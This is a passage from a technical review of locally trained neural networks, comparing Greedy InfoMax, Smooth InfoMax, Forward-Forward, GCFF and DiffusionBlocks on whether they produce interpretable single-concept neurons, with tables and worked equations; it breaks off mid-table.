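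### What Greedy InfoMax's blocks hold

Löwe and colleagues split a ResNet-50 into three gradient-isolated blocks and trained it on STL-10, a set of mostly unlabelled images. They cut each image into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches, and each block had to recognise patches up to five rows further down. A linear probe on the final hidden state then classified the images. The end-to-end counterpart is contrastive predictive coding (CPC), for which van den Oord's group designed InfoNCE. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

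| Loss | End to end | Isolated blocks |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, no labels | 80.5 ± 3.1 | 81.9 ± 0.3 |
| Classification | 71.4 | 65.2 |

Greedy InfoMax beat greedy supervised training by 16.7 points, but most of that gap comes from the loss and the extra unlabelled images, since InfoNCE also improved the end-to-end network by 9.1 points. Isolating the blocks lowered performance by 6.2 points with the classification loss. With InfoNCE it had no measurable effect, because the 1.4-point gain was smaller than the variation between CPC runs. Löwe and colleagues concluded that maximising mutual information suits greedy training unusually well. They argue that the loss also puts a lower limit on the information shared by a block's output and its future input, which encourages each block to preserve what it receives.

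The advantage was less clear for speech. On LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks, Greedy InfoMax identified the speaker 99.4% of the time and CPC 99.6%. Greedy InfoMax identified phones, the distinct sounds that make up words, 62.5% of the time and CPC 64.9%. Supervised training reached 73.4% on phones when greedy and 77.7% when end-to-end, so training blocks in isolation modestly reduced accuracy under both losses.

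Linear probes after each of Greedy InfoMax's five layers identified the speaker more accurately at each successive layer. CPC's middle layers did about as well, even though their only training signal came from the loss at the end of the network. When the networks were trained with labels instead, the end-to-end network's middle layers lagged behind the greedy one's. The clearest interpretability gain in locally trained classifiers is that information can be decoded from earlier layers, but this advantage mostly disappears when both networks learn with InfoNCE.

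As evidence about single neurons, Löwe and colleagues chose neurons from each of the three blocks and displayed four image patches that strongly excited each one. The patches for neurons in later blocks had more meaningful content in common, and the paper concludes that neurons "appear to extract increasingly semantic features". Four strong examples can suggest what a neuron responds to but can't rule out that it also responds to something unrelated. The paper shows no matching pictures for CPC. End-to-end networks can develop a similar progression. *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (Römer and Dickscheid, 2026) cites a study of end-to-end image transformers in which neurons in early layers responded to colours and textures and those in later layers to class-like concepts.

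### Noise with a price on information

In *Smooth InfoMax*, Denoodt, de Boer and Oramas (2024) accept that Greedy InfoMax classifies well but write that "analyzing the learned representations remains difficult". A single concept may be spread across many activations. There may also be gaps between the hidden states of real inputs, so a researcher who alters a hidden state to see what it means can produce one that corresponds to no sensible input. They take their remedy from the β-variational autoencoder (β-VAE), a network that compresses its input into a noisy code and then rebuilds the input from it.

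A Smooth InfoMax block computes a mean μ and a spread σ for each of its 512 activations, and draws the hidden state at random:

z = μ + σ ⊙ ε,

where ε is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, spread 1) and ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The block's loss is InfoNCE plus β times a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it measures the distance between the block's output distribution and the standard normal, and works out as

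½ Σ_i (μ_i² + σ_i² − log σ_i² − 1).

An activation with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input adds nothing to this sum and carries no information about the input. An activation with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 gives a fairly precise signal and adds ½(4 + 0.01 + 4.61 − 1) = 3.81. An activation's average KL term is at least as large as the mutual information between that activation and the input. Training therefore tends to turn activations into noise unless they help enough with the neighbour test. Denoodt and colleagues set β to 0.01, the largest value that did not collapse every output into noise.

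The Smooth InfoMax paper makes two conjectures about the hidden states. The first is that they will fill the region around the origin without gaps, because each input patch occupies a small cloud of points and the KL term pulls the clouds together. The second is that a small move within this region will change the encoded content only slightly, because all the points in a cloud must represent the same patch. The paper also predicts disentanglement, citing earlier arguments about β-VAEs, meaning that each activation should capture a different property of the data.

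The case for disentanglement is plausible but incomplete. A standard normal distribution in many dimensions is the same in every direction, so pulling hidden states towards it doesn't favour any set of axes. But the block adds noise to each activation independently. If some activations are precise and others noisy, rotating the hidden state would mix the two kinds and correlate their noise, which the block can't produce. Individual activations can therefore matter in a way they don't under InfoNCE alone. This argument applies whether or not gradients cross between blocks.

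The extra term lowers speaker-identification accuracy. In the version for the machine learning conference ECML-PKDD, Denoodt et al. (2025) report that a linear probe on the third block of Smooth InfoMax identified LibriSpeech speakers 94.3% of the time, compared with 98.6% for Greedy InfoMax. The error rate was therefore about four times as high, at 5.7% rather than 1.4%.

### How many activations a sound needs

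To look more closely inside the network, Denoodt and colleagues made 851 short recordings of one person saying nonsense words, such as "gi-ga-bu", built from a set of nine syllables. Because the words use so few distinct syllables, describing one should take far fewer than 512 activations.

They froze the network and trained a decoder to turn hidden states back into sound. They then decoded points along a straight line between the hidden states of "bidi" and "baga". The sound changed gradually, without jumps or obvious nonsense, as the second conjecture predicts. This test covers only one pair of sounds in Smooth InfoMax, so it doesn't show that Greedy InfoMax would have done worse. The decoder also reproduced vowels more reliably than consonants. InfoNCE favours information that lasts across patches, and vowels last longer, so the blocks had probably discarded some of the consonant information,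 which a smooth hidden space can't recover.

In a quantitative test, Denoodt and colleagues next took the hidden states of a starting sound and a target sound, found the N activations that differed most between the two, and copied those N values from the target into the start. They decoded the mixture and measured its distance from the decoded target. An error of 100% means the copying brought the sound no closer to the target, and 0% means it reproduced the target. (The printed formula divides by the distance between the start and the mixture, but the reported values make sense only if the divisor is the distance between the start and the target.) The table gives the percentage errors for the nonsense words.

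| Block | Activations copied | CPC, end to end | Greedy InfoMax | Smooth InfoMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 84.7 | 82.4 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 256 | 54.1 | 24.3 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 64 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 21.0 |
| 2 | 256 | 24.5 | 27.5 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 28.0 |
| 3 | 256 | 44.3 | 31.8 | 7.7 |

In Smooth InfoMax, 64 activations had roughly the same effect as 256 in Greedy InfoMax. The difference was smaller on real speech. On LibriSpeech, Denoodt et al. found that copying 64 activations in the third block left an error of 52.0% in Smooth InfoMax and 65.7% in Greedy InfoMax. On average across the blocks, Smooth InfoMax needed about half as many activations as Greedy InfoMax.

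This leaves anyone inspecting the network with fewer activations to study, which is a real gain. But it only measures how concentrated the information is, which is one part of the single-unit test. The error would be just as low if each of the 64 activations mixed vowel, consonant and position in the word. The experiment also changes hidden states, but it measures the effect on the output of a decoder trained afterwards. An intervention test would have to measure the effect on the network's own later blocks.

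### Locality or the penalty?

Smooth InfoMax and Greedy InfoMax were both trained locally, so comparing them can't show that local training makes a network easier to interpret. They differ in the random sampling and the KL term. Isolating the effect of local training requires comparing Greedy InfoMax with CPC, which used the same loss and nearly the same architecture but no gradient isolation.

With 64 activations copied, isolating the blocks changed the error by at most 3.4 points, raising it in one block and lowering it in the other two. Adding the sampling and the KL term lowered the error by 53 to 64 points in every block. With 256 activations copied, Greedy InfoMax had a clear lead over CPC in the first and third blocks, which is some evidence for locality, but with 32 or fewer, CPC was slightly ahead in every block. Denoodt and colleagues describe Greedy InfoMax and CPC as similarly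 entangled.

Another of their measurements instead slightly favors end-to-end training. They trained a linear probe to identify the vowel and counted how many of its weights were close to zero, reasoning that many near-zero weights mean that few activations carry information about the vowel. CPC did somewhat better than Greedy InfoMax in the first block, and they suggest that end-to-end training may give the network more "breathing room" to build up its representations across layers. This too is weak evidence, since the first-block probe was only 70.3% accurate on CPC, compared with 95.9% on Greedy InfoMax, and the weights of an inaccurate probe are a poor guide to where information lies.

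A full test would need a fourth network, trained end to end with the same sampling and KL term at the same layers. Denoodt et al. write that their regularizer also works in end-to-end networks and link to a toy example with images, but they report no interpretability measurements from it. Their conference paper also leaves CPC out of the tests of how information is spread. Until someone measures the fourth network, the simplest reading is that the KL term accounts for most of the improvement in interpretability.

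Locality might still help the KL term. Each isolated block is trained on its own trade-off between information and penalty, whereas in an end-to-end network, gradients from later layers could push an early layer to keep more activations in use. But the later layers might need the information those activations carry, in which case a tidier early layer would worsen their performance. Smooth InfoMax does not show how large either effect is.

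### Larger networks trained without labels

The same question arises with other losses that need no labels. Siddiqui, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale*, split a ResNet-50 into four isolated blocks and trained it on ImageNet with Barlow Twins, a loss that compares two distorted copies of each image. If C_ij is the correlation between feature i of one copy and feature j of the other, the loss is

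Σ_i (1 − C_ii)² + λ Σ_{i≠j} C_ij².

The first sum rewards features that stay the same under distortion, and the second rewards features that don't repeat each other. The second sum doesn't necessarily push each of the block's neurons towards its own concept, because the loss acts on the 8,192 outputs of the auxiliary head, not on those neurons. Neurons can also be uncorrelated and still respond to mixtures of concepts.

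A linear probe reached 70.48% accuracy on the blockwise network and 71.57% on the end-to-end one. When Siddiqui and colleagues computed the correlations on the blocks' features, without the heads, the first block differed most from its end-to-end counterpart. Its features were more stable under distortion than its counterpart's, while the last block's were less stable. Several changes that made early blocks better at classification, including training them with labels, made the final block worse. The blockwise network was also less robust to degraded images, partly because it was less accurate to begin with. None of these measurements concerns the meaning of individual neurons.

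Siddiqui and colleagues also tried to give the blocks different tasks by varying λ from block to block, feeding each block different distortions, and sending images to blocks by difficulty. None of this improved accuracy substantially. The blocks could still have distinct roles, but these results suggest that making their tasks different is harder than people usually assume when they argue for local objectives.

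Even the loss can be a poor guide to what a hidden state contains. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, which also used Barlow Twins, the widest four-layer greedy networks overtook the end-to-end ones in accuracy despite finishing with a higher loss.

Römer and Dickscheid made the most detailed comparison of layers, using small video transformers. They hid 90% of each clip and trained each block to reconstruct the missing parts through its own decoder. The end-to-end version had a single decoder after the last block. They then probed both networks for simple properties of moving stripes (such as orientation), relations between two sets of stripes, and the action in a real video.

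Relations and actions were easier to decode from the early blocks of the locally trained network than from the same depth of the end-to-end one. Simple properties were slightly harder to decode, by about two percentage points in the first block. The later local blocks barely changed the hidden states, whose similarity before and after a block was mostly above 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last block sometimes made the action harder to decode. As with Sakamoto and Sato's image classifiers, an observer could learn more from the early blocks but would struggle to say what the late ones were for.

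The experimenters also tested where in the frame the information came from. When they blanked out all but one patch of a clip of moving stripes, probe accuracy fell more in the local network than in the end-to-end one from the second block onward. Local training may have spread the information over more patches, which would make it harder to trace a decision to a particular part of the frame.

Römer and Dickscheid caution that their local network differs from the end-to-end one in both its isolated gradients and its reconstruction loss after every block. They suspect that the placement of the losses may explain why relations and actions become readable earlier. An end-to-end network with the same loss after every block would separate the two effects, but they didn't train one.

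## Forward-Forward networks and single-concept neurons

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm in 2022, partly because backpropagation seems an unlikely model of how brains learn. Each layer has its own loss, and no gradient passes between layers. Local classification losses mainly made early layers easier to probe, but Forward-Forward makes single neurons more selective. After training, only a few neurons in a layer respond to any one input, and different classes tend to activate different groups of neurons.

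### Goodness and the threshold

The Forward-Forward algorithm trains each layer to respond strongly to real examples (positive data) and weakly to fake ones (negative data). *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Adamson, 2025) describes the usual set-up for handwritten digits. Ten pixels in the picture's black border stand for the ten possible labels, and one is lit. A picture of a 3 with the "3" pixel lit is positive, and the same picture with the "7" pixel lit is negative. Every digit and every label pixel appears in both sets, so a layer can separate the sets only by detecting whether the label matches the picture.

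The strength of a layer's response is its goodness, G. Hinton's original definition is the sum of the squared activations, and some versions use the mean instead. A threshold, θ, turns goodness into a probability that the input is positive:

p = σ(G − θ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Training changes the layer's weights to raise p for positive inputs and lower it for negative ones. The algorithm is named for its two forward passes, one on each kind of data, which replace backpropagation's forward and backward passes.

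Take a layer of four neurons, define goodness as the mean, and set the threshold at 2.

| | Positive input | Negative input |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 4, 0, 0, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Goodness | (16 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 5 | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 |
| Probability of being positive | σ(3) = 0.95 | σ(−1) = 0.27 |
| Loss | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Activations after normalisation | 0.89, 0, 0, 0.45 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

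The last row shows what the next layer receives. Normalisation divides the activations by their length, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Without this step, the second layer could reach high goodness on positive inputs by copying the first layer's output, without learning anything. After normalisation, both lists have length 1, so copying them would give a goodness of 0.25 on both inputs. The second layer therefore has to use the pattern of activity to tell the inputs apart.

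To classify a new picture, the experimenter runs it through the network once per label, with that label's pixel lit, and picks the label with the highest total goodness.

Forward-Forward applies its loss directly to the activations, so it needs no trained auxiliary head. Training therefore can't mix the hidden units as freely as it can under a linear classification head or InfoNCE, where the head can compensate for the mixing. But the loss itself doesn't favour a few active neurons over many, because goodness depends only on the length of the activation vector, which rotation doesn't change. For example, four activations of 2.24 would give the same goodness of 5 as the two active neurons in the table.

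The layers also all have the same task, so their roles are as unspecified as those in a greedily trained classifier. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than a single deep network. Adamson trained networks of 2 to 32 layers on handwritten digits, with 30 runs of each of ten designs. Deeper layers took longer to become accurate at separating positive from negative inputs. The number of layers after a given layer did not affect how long it took, as expected when later layers pass nothing back. The accuracy of early layers also correlated more closely with the accuracy of the whole network than that of late layers did. This is weak evidence about roles, because Adamson pooled measurements from all stages of training, and two quantities that both rise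 during training will correlate even if neither depends on the other.

### Sparse groups of neurons for each class

In *Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm*, Tosato, Basile and colleagues (2023) found that each class activated its own small group of neurons, which they call an ensemble, while the other neurons stayed almost silent. They compare these ensembles to those that neuroscientists have observed in the sensory areas of the brain.

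The experiment compared three networks, one trained with Forward-Forward, one with backpropagation on the same goodness objective, and one with ordinary backpropagation. The second network is a control, unusual in this field, that separates the effect of the loss from the effect of local training. The table gives the sparsity of each network's first layer on handwritten digits. Values near 1 mean that very few neurons are active.

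| Training method | Sparsity |
|---|---|
| Forward-Forward | 0.922 |
| Backpropagation on goodness | 0.895 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 0.315 |

Switching from the ordinary loss to goodness raised sparsity by 0.580, while switching from backpropagation to Forward-Forward added only 0.027. About 96% of the increase therefore comes from the objective. The tests of Smooth InfoMax suggested the same but lacked this control.

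Sparsity also doesn't guarantee that a neuron has one meaning. Tosato and colleagues trained another network with ordinary backpropagation and an L1 penalty, a standard way to push many values to zero. It became as sparse as the Forward-Forward network, but its groups of neurons for different classes overlapped. The goodness objective evidently has an effect that a plain sparsity penalty doesn't, and this effect is more interesting for the single-unit test than the sparsity itself.

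The label pixel makes class-specific neurons harder to interpret. A Forward-Forward network receives the class as part of its input, whereas an ordinary classifier must infer it from the picture. A neuron that responds only to 3s might be detecting the shape of a 3, the lit pixel, or the combination. The loss rewards the combination, because neither the shape nor the pixel alone distinguishes positive from negative inputs. But a neuron that mostly follows the pixel could still contribute to the layer's goodness, and it would look class-specific while revealing nothing about how the network recognises digits. Changing the pixel while keeping the picture fixed, and measuring each neuron's response, would separate these cases.

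These neurons may also encode information other than the class. *A Contrastive Symmetric Forward-Forward Algorithm (SFFA) for Continual Learning Tasks* (Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and Garcia-Bringas, 2024) cites work by Ororbia and Mali in which a simple decoder could rebuild the input from the network's hidden states. The hidden states therefore preserve information that later layers need, in contrast to the information collapse in greedy classifiers. But this also means that at least some neurons must carry details of the individual picture as well as its class, which is leakage.

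Other studies of Forward-Forward networks are less specific. *Training Convolutional Neural Networks with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (2023) applies class activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to a decision, and concludes that the networks learn "meaningful and complementary features". These maps show where the evidence is, but a neuron that responds to the right part of an image can still respond to several unrelated things there.

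### Why activity becomes sparse

Since goodness doesn't reward sparsity directly, something in the course of training must produce it. Yukun Yang (2023), in *A theory for the sparsity emerged in the Forward Forward algorithm*, worked out when a single training step makes the response to one input sparser. Yang measures the sparsity of a list h of n activations as

S(h) = (√n − ‖h‖₁/‖h‖₂)/(√n − 1),

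where ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the activations and ‖h‖₂ is their length. The activations can't be negative, because the layer uses ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. S is 1 if only one neuron is active and 0 if all are equally active. For the positive input in the four-neuron example, the sum is 6 and the length is 4.47, so S is 0.66.

A training step makes the list sparser when the length grows by a larger percentage than the sum. If the strongest activation rises from 4 to 5, the sum grows by 17%, the length grows by 20%, and S rises to 0.70. If the weaker one rises from 2 to 3 instead, S falls to 0.60. Sparsity therefore increases when training mostly strengthens the most active neurons or mostly weakens the less active ones.

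Yang's first theorem covers training steps that lower the goodness of every input in a batch. It gives a condition, based on how similar the inputs and their activations are, under which the response to a particular input becomes sparser. In a layer with random weights, 59,993 of the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits met this condition. But the theorem also implies that raising goodness would make activity less sparse for the same inputs, so it can't explain why positive inputs, whose goodness rises, also end up with sparse activity.

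The second theorem covers the whole algorithm, with positive and negative data together. The response to an input becomes sparser if

(A₊ − A₋)/‖h‖₁ < (B₊ − B₋)/‖h‖₂.

A₊ adds up the activity that each positive example in the batch produces in the neurons that are active for this input, giving more weight to examples that resemble the input. A₋ does the same for the negative examples. The difference between A₊ and A₋ is proportional to the change in the sum of the activations. B₊ and B₋ also depend on how closely each example's pattern of activity matches the input's, and their difference is proportional to the change in length. The inequality therefore expresses, in terms of the data, the condition that the length must grow proportionally faster than the sum.

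When Yang trained a layer of 2,000 neurons on handwritten digits, the layer's activity became sparser for more than half of the inputs in a batch at most steps, for both positive and negative data. The share of inputs that met the condition followed the same trend but didn't match it exactly. Yang leaves open why most inputs should meet the condition. The proofs also assume a very wide layer and steps so small that no neuron switches on or off. Strictly, they explain how activity becomes more uneven among neurons that are already active, but not how other neurons become inactive.

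The theorems concern a single layer, so there are no layer boundaries for gradients to cross, and local and end-to-end training on goodness are the same. This fits the finding by Tosato and colleagues that backpropagation on goodness gives almost the same sparsity as local training.

### Neurons reserved for one category

*Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, July 2026) makes the strongest claim yet for locally trained neurons. Tang, Qi and colleagues reasoned that brains learn by local rules and contain highly selective neurons arranged in levels of increasing abstraction, so a local algorithm might produce the same kind of neuron. They wanted an alternative to sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for finding concepts inside a network. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild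 a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, each ideally standing for one concept. It can't capture a concept that no single direction expresses, and it returns its concepts as an unsorted list.

The GCFF algorithm starts from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent whole images. These come from CLIP, a model trained end to end to match images with captions. GCFF trains a small three-layer network, or module, on the embeddings. Each training input is the sum of two images' embeddings, and it is positive if the images belong to the same broad category and negative if they don't.

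The module's neurons are divided equally among the categories, a step called class-specific routing. If a layer has M neurons and there are C categories, each category gets M/C of them. The groups share no weights, so the module is really C small networks side by side. STL-10 has ten classes and so gives ten groups, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet are merged into about 300 categories. Each layer has the loss

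L = −E[log σ(G(x₊) − θ₊)] − E[log σ(θ₋ − G(x₋))],

where x₊ is a positive pair, x₋ is a negative pair, E is an average over pairs, and G is the mean squared activation of the group in use. This is Hinton's loss with a separate threshold for each kind of data.

Tang and colleagues argue that because each group receives only its own category, it can't learn what separates dogs from vehicles and has to discover distinctions among dogs. Their training pairs seem to contradict this. Half of every negative pair comes from another category, so the loss rewards a group for responding less when another category is mixed in, which requires distinguishing between categories. A positive pair of two dog breeds rewards a response to whatever the breeds have in common. Neither part of the loss specifically rewards a neuron for responding to a single breed.

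Routing also builds in the class-specific groups that Tosato and colleagues had found emerging without it. If an engineer reserves neurons for dogs and trains them to respond to dogs, their doing so is little evidence about local training. Researchers could still discover what individual neurons within a group represent and whether they stay inactive for images of other classes.

### How the neurons were scored

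To measure this, Tang and colleagues recorded each neuron's response to every image in the evaluation set and took the 20 images that activated it most strongly. They calculated how similar those images were in CLIP's embedding space and kept the neurons whose images were most alike. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, described each of the 20 images and wrote one sentence naming the concept they shared. GPT-5.4-mini and a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, then judged from the descriptions whether that concept was present in each image.

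Across 430 neurons and 8,600 images, GPT-5.4-mini gave an average score of 0.829 and Gemini-3-Flash gave 0.824, meaning that the proposed concept appeared in an average of 16 to 17 of a neuron's top 20 images. The two judges agreed on 91.0% of images. Because both marked the concept as present in most images, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's κ, which corrects for this, was 0.687, so the judging was fairly reliable.

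The scores describe the best neurons' strongest responses well, but they are a poor estimate of how monosemantic the network is. They leave out the neurons whose top images were inconsistent, which are the ones most likely to be polysemantic. The selection also used similarity in the same CLIP space that the module takes as input. The paper describes choosing the top 20 neurons per layer, which would give 120 across three layers and two datasets, but it doesn't explain why the total is 430.

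Even for the chosen neurons, the judges saw only images that strongly activated the neuron. A test of meaning would also include images that don't activate it, to check that the concept is absent from them. Without that check, a description as vague as "an animal outdoors" can score highly. The neuron's weaker responses could also be to something unrelated. The same limitation applies to the strongly activating patches that Löwe and colleagues displayed for Greedy InfoMax.

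Most importantly, Tang and colleagues don't score any other method the same way. They introduce GCFF as an alternative to sparse autoencoders but report no scores for a sparse autoencoder, CLIP's own neurons, or a GCFF module with random weights. A random module would be a useful check because CLIP already places images with similar meanings close together. Some random combinations of its embedding dimensions would respond most strongly to 20 similar images, and selecting the most consistent neurons would find them.

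A test of locality would keep the routing, the pairs and the three layers, but train each group end to end on the goodness of its last layer. This would take little compute because the layers are small. Until someone runs it, we can't attribute the 0.829 result to the absence of gradients between layers, especially since the concepts come from a CLIP model that was trained end to end.

### Does abstraction rise with depth?

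Tang and colleagues also claim in the title that the neurons form a hierarchy. In the paper's examples, a neuron in the first layer responds to eggnog. One in the second layer responds to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, which look different but all fasten or link things. One in the third responds to images with water in the background, whatever is in front of it. The training didn't specify how abstract each layer should be, and Tang and colleagues conclude that depth alone produced the hierarchy.

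The evidence for the order is a set of example pictures. The paper doesn't define a measure of abstraction, report scores by layer, or show a random sample of neurons from each layer. With many neurons to choose from, one could find a concrete concept in one layer and a broad one in another even if the layers didn't differ on average. It also isn't obvious that water in the background is more abstract than fastening.

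The second-layer neuron responds to both necklaces and padlocks, which probably belong to different categories, although its group was trained to respond to only one. If so, nothing in training rewarded the neuron for treating them alike, and the link most likely comes from CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote. The hierarchy would then come partly from an end-to-end network. Testing whether the module builds it would require switching off particular first-layer neurons, or a similar intervention, and checking whether the second-layer neuron stops responding to the corresponding objects.

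Tang and colleagues also trained GCFF networks from scratch, without CLIP, to see how well they classify. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 98.8 | 87.9 | 91.7 | 65.9 |
| Original Forward-Forward | 94.0 | 60.6 | – | – |
| GCFF | 98.4 | 75.8 | 68.4 | 49.9 |

GCFF is the best of the Forward-Forward methods the paper compares. On CIFAR-10, it scores 15.2 points above the original algorithm but 12.1 below backpropagation, and on STL-10 it trails backpropagation by 23.3 points. The paper takes these results to confirm that interpretability doesn't come at the expense of performance. But it scores the meaning of neurons only in the modules attached to CLIP, so it is unknown whether the networks trained from scratch have single-concept neurons.

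### The neurons of end-to-end networks

The search for a new route to monosemantic neurons rests on the view that neurons in ordinary networks mix too many concepts to be interpreted individually. This view was standard for years, but several studies of end-to-end networks challenged it in late 2026. In support of the standard view, Anthropic (2023) had written that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", citing a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

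Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire helped establish this view but now argues that it rested on misread evidence. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% aren't yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one regards as a single thing.

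Cammarata's result for image networks is more directly relevant to what makes a network interpretable. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds, rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. If this is right, ordinary improvements to an end-to-end network can improve the interpretability of single neurons more than any local objective has been shown to, and a comparison with an old end-to-end architecture would overstate the benefit of local training.

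*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, puts the idea to harder tests than the GCFF neurons have faced. The researchers used AI agents to describe each neuron in a larger Qwen model. A judge model that saw only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also intervened on the network itself. When they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, they recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored. They found that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant function, but accept that some are "genuinely polysemantic".

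Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, suggest why earlier work found more mixing. That work mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire, while they looked at what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to the Gospel writer John and to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. These inputs have nothing to do with each other, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this isn't quite monosemanticity. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

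Such neurons can already be useful in end-to-end models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers picked out neurons that detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. Adding those neurons' outputs steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

These figures can't be compared directly with GCFF's 0.829 because they come from language models, use different definitions of a concept, and test different things. But they raise the standard local training has to meet. The GCFF paper doesn't compare its neurons with those of any end-to-end network.

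Even if its neurons have clear meanings, a large model is hard to follow because so many of them act at once. Tigges and colleagues could silence the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in their model's selected experts (the parts it switches on for a given word) with only a 2.9% rise in loss. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word or word fragment grew about twentyfold. Forward-Forward's very sparse layers might reduce that number if they stayed sparse in large models. So far the algorithm has done badly on modern architectures, reaching only 7.85% accuracy on a vision transformer in tests by the developers of DiffusionBlocks, a newer method of training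 blocks separately.

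## DiffusionBlocks and NoProp: each block removes part of the noise

Most of the local methods described so far give every block the same loss, so the engineer can't say in advance how the blocks will divide the work. DiffusionBlocks and NoProp, both from 2025, divide the task of recovering a clean target from a noisy copy by assigning each block its own level of noise. Their main purpose is to save memory and let blocks train in parallel, but they also come closer than most methods to specifying what each block does.

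### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model is a network that generates images or other data by removing noise in steps. To train one, engineers take a clean example y, add random noise, and train the network to estimate y from the result. The noisy version is

z = y + σε,

where ε is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and σ, the noise level, sets their size. The network's estimate is D(z, σ), and its loss is the squared error ‖D(z, σ) − y‖², multiplied by a weight that depends on σ. To generate something new, the network starts from pure noise at a high σ and repeatedly replaces it with a slightly cleaner version.

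At high noise levels, many clean examples could have produced the same z. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is then their average, weighted by how probable each one is given z. Suppose the only possible targets are −1 and +1, equally common, and z is 1. If σ is 2, the best estimate is 0.24, a hedged guess, because noise of that size could easily have moved either target to 1. If σ is 0.5, the best estimate under the same loss is 0.999, because the target is almost certainly +1.

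The loss at one noise level doesn't depend on what the network does at any other level. An ordinary diffusion model uses one set of weights for all noise levels. *DiffusionBlocks* (Shing and Akiba, 2025) instead assigns each range of noise levels to a different block of layers, and applies this to networks that weren't designed for diffusion.

### A residual update as a denoising step

Many modern networks, including ResNets and transformers (the architecture behind most language models), are built from residual layers, which add a learned change to their input:

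z′ = z + g(z).

Earlier researchers had noticed that this resembles Euler's method, which follows a curve by taking short straight steps. In a diffusion model, the curve leads from noise to a clean example, and its slope is

dz/dσ = −σ ∇ log p_σ(z).

Here p_σ is the distribution of noisy examples at level σ. The gradient ∇ log p_σ(z), known as the score, points towards more probable values of z. A trained denoiser provides an estimate of the score, (D(z, σ) − z)/σ², and substituting it turns the slope into (z − D(z, σ))/σ. A step from σ down to a lower level σ′ multiplies this slope by σ′ − σ, which gives

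z′ = z + ((σ − σ′)/σ)(D(z, σ) − z).

The second term plays the part of g(z). If the noise level halves, z moves halfway to the estimate. (The paper prints the last bracket the other way round, which would push z away from the estimate.)

In a classifier, the target is the label, and every block also receives the picture, x. Suppose there are three classes and the picture shows a cat. The label is one-hot, meaning a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The state's noise level starts at 1, then falls to 0.5 after the first step and 0.1 after the second.

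| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| State at noise level 1 | 0.90 | 1.40 | −0.80 |
| First estimate | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| State at noise level 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| Second estimate | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| State at noise level 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.25 | −0.07 |

After the first step, the estimate already favours "cat", but "dog" still has the highest value in the state because the state still contains a lot of the original noise. At high noise levels, an observer should therefore read the estimate rather than the state.

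### Dividing the noise among three blocks

Shing and Akiba took their noise levels from a standard recipe for image diffusion, in which log σ follows a normal distribution with mean −1.2 and standard deviation 1.2. The recipe concentrates on intermediate levels, where there is most to learn. Very high noise leaves little to recover, and very low noise leaves little to remove. Each block gets an equal share of the probability, so the boundary below which a share p of the noise levels falls is

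σ = exp(−1.2 + 1.2 Φ⁻¹(p)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal distribution reaches p. With three blocks, p is 1/3 and 2/3, and Φ⁻¹(p) is −0.43 and 0.43. The boundaries are therefore about 0.18 and 0.51, ignoring the recipe's cut-offs at 0.002 and 80, which hardly affect them.

| Block | Range with equal probability | Range with equal steps in log σ |
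|---|---|---|
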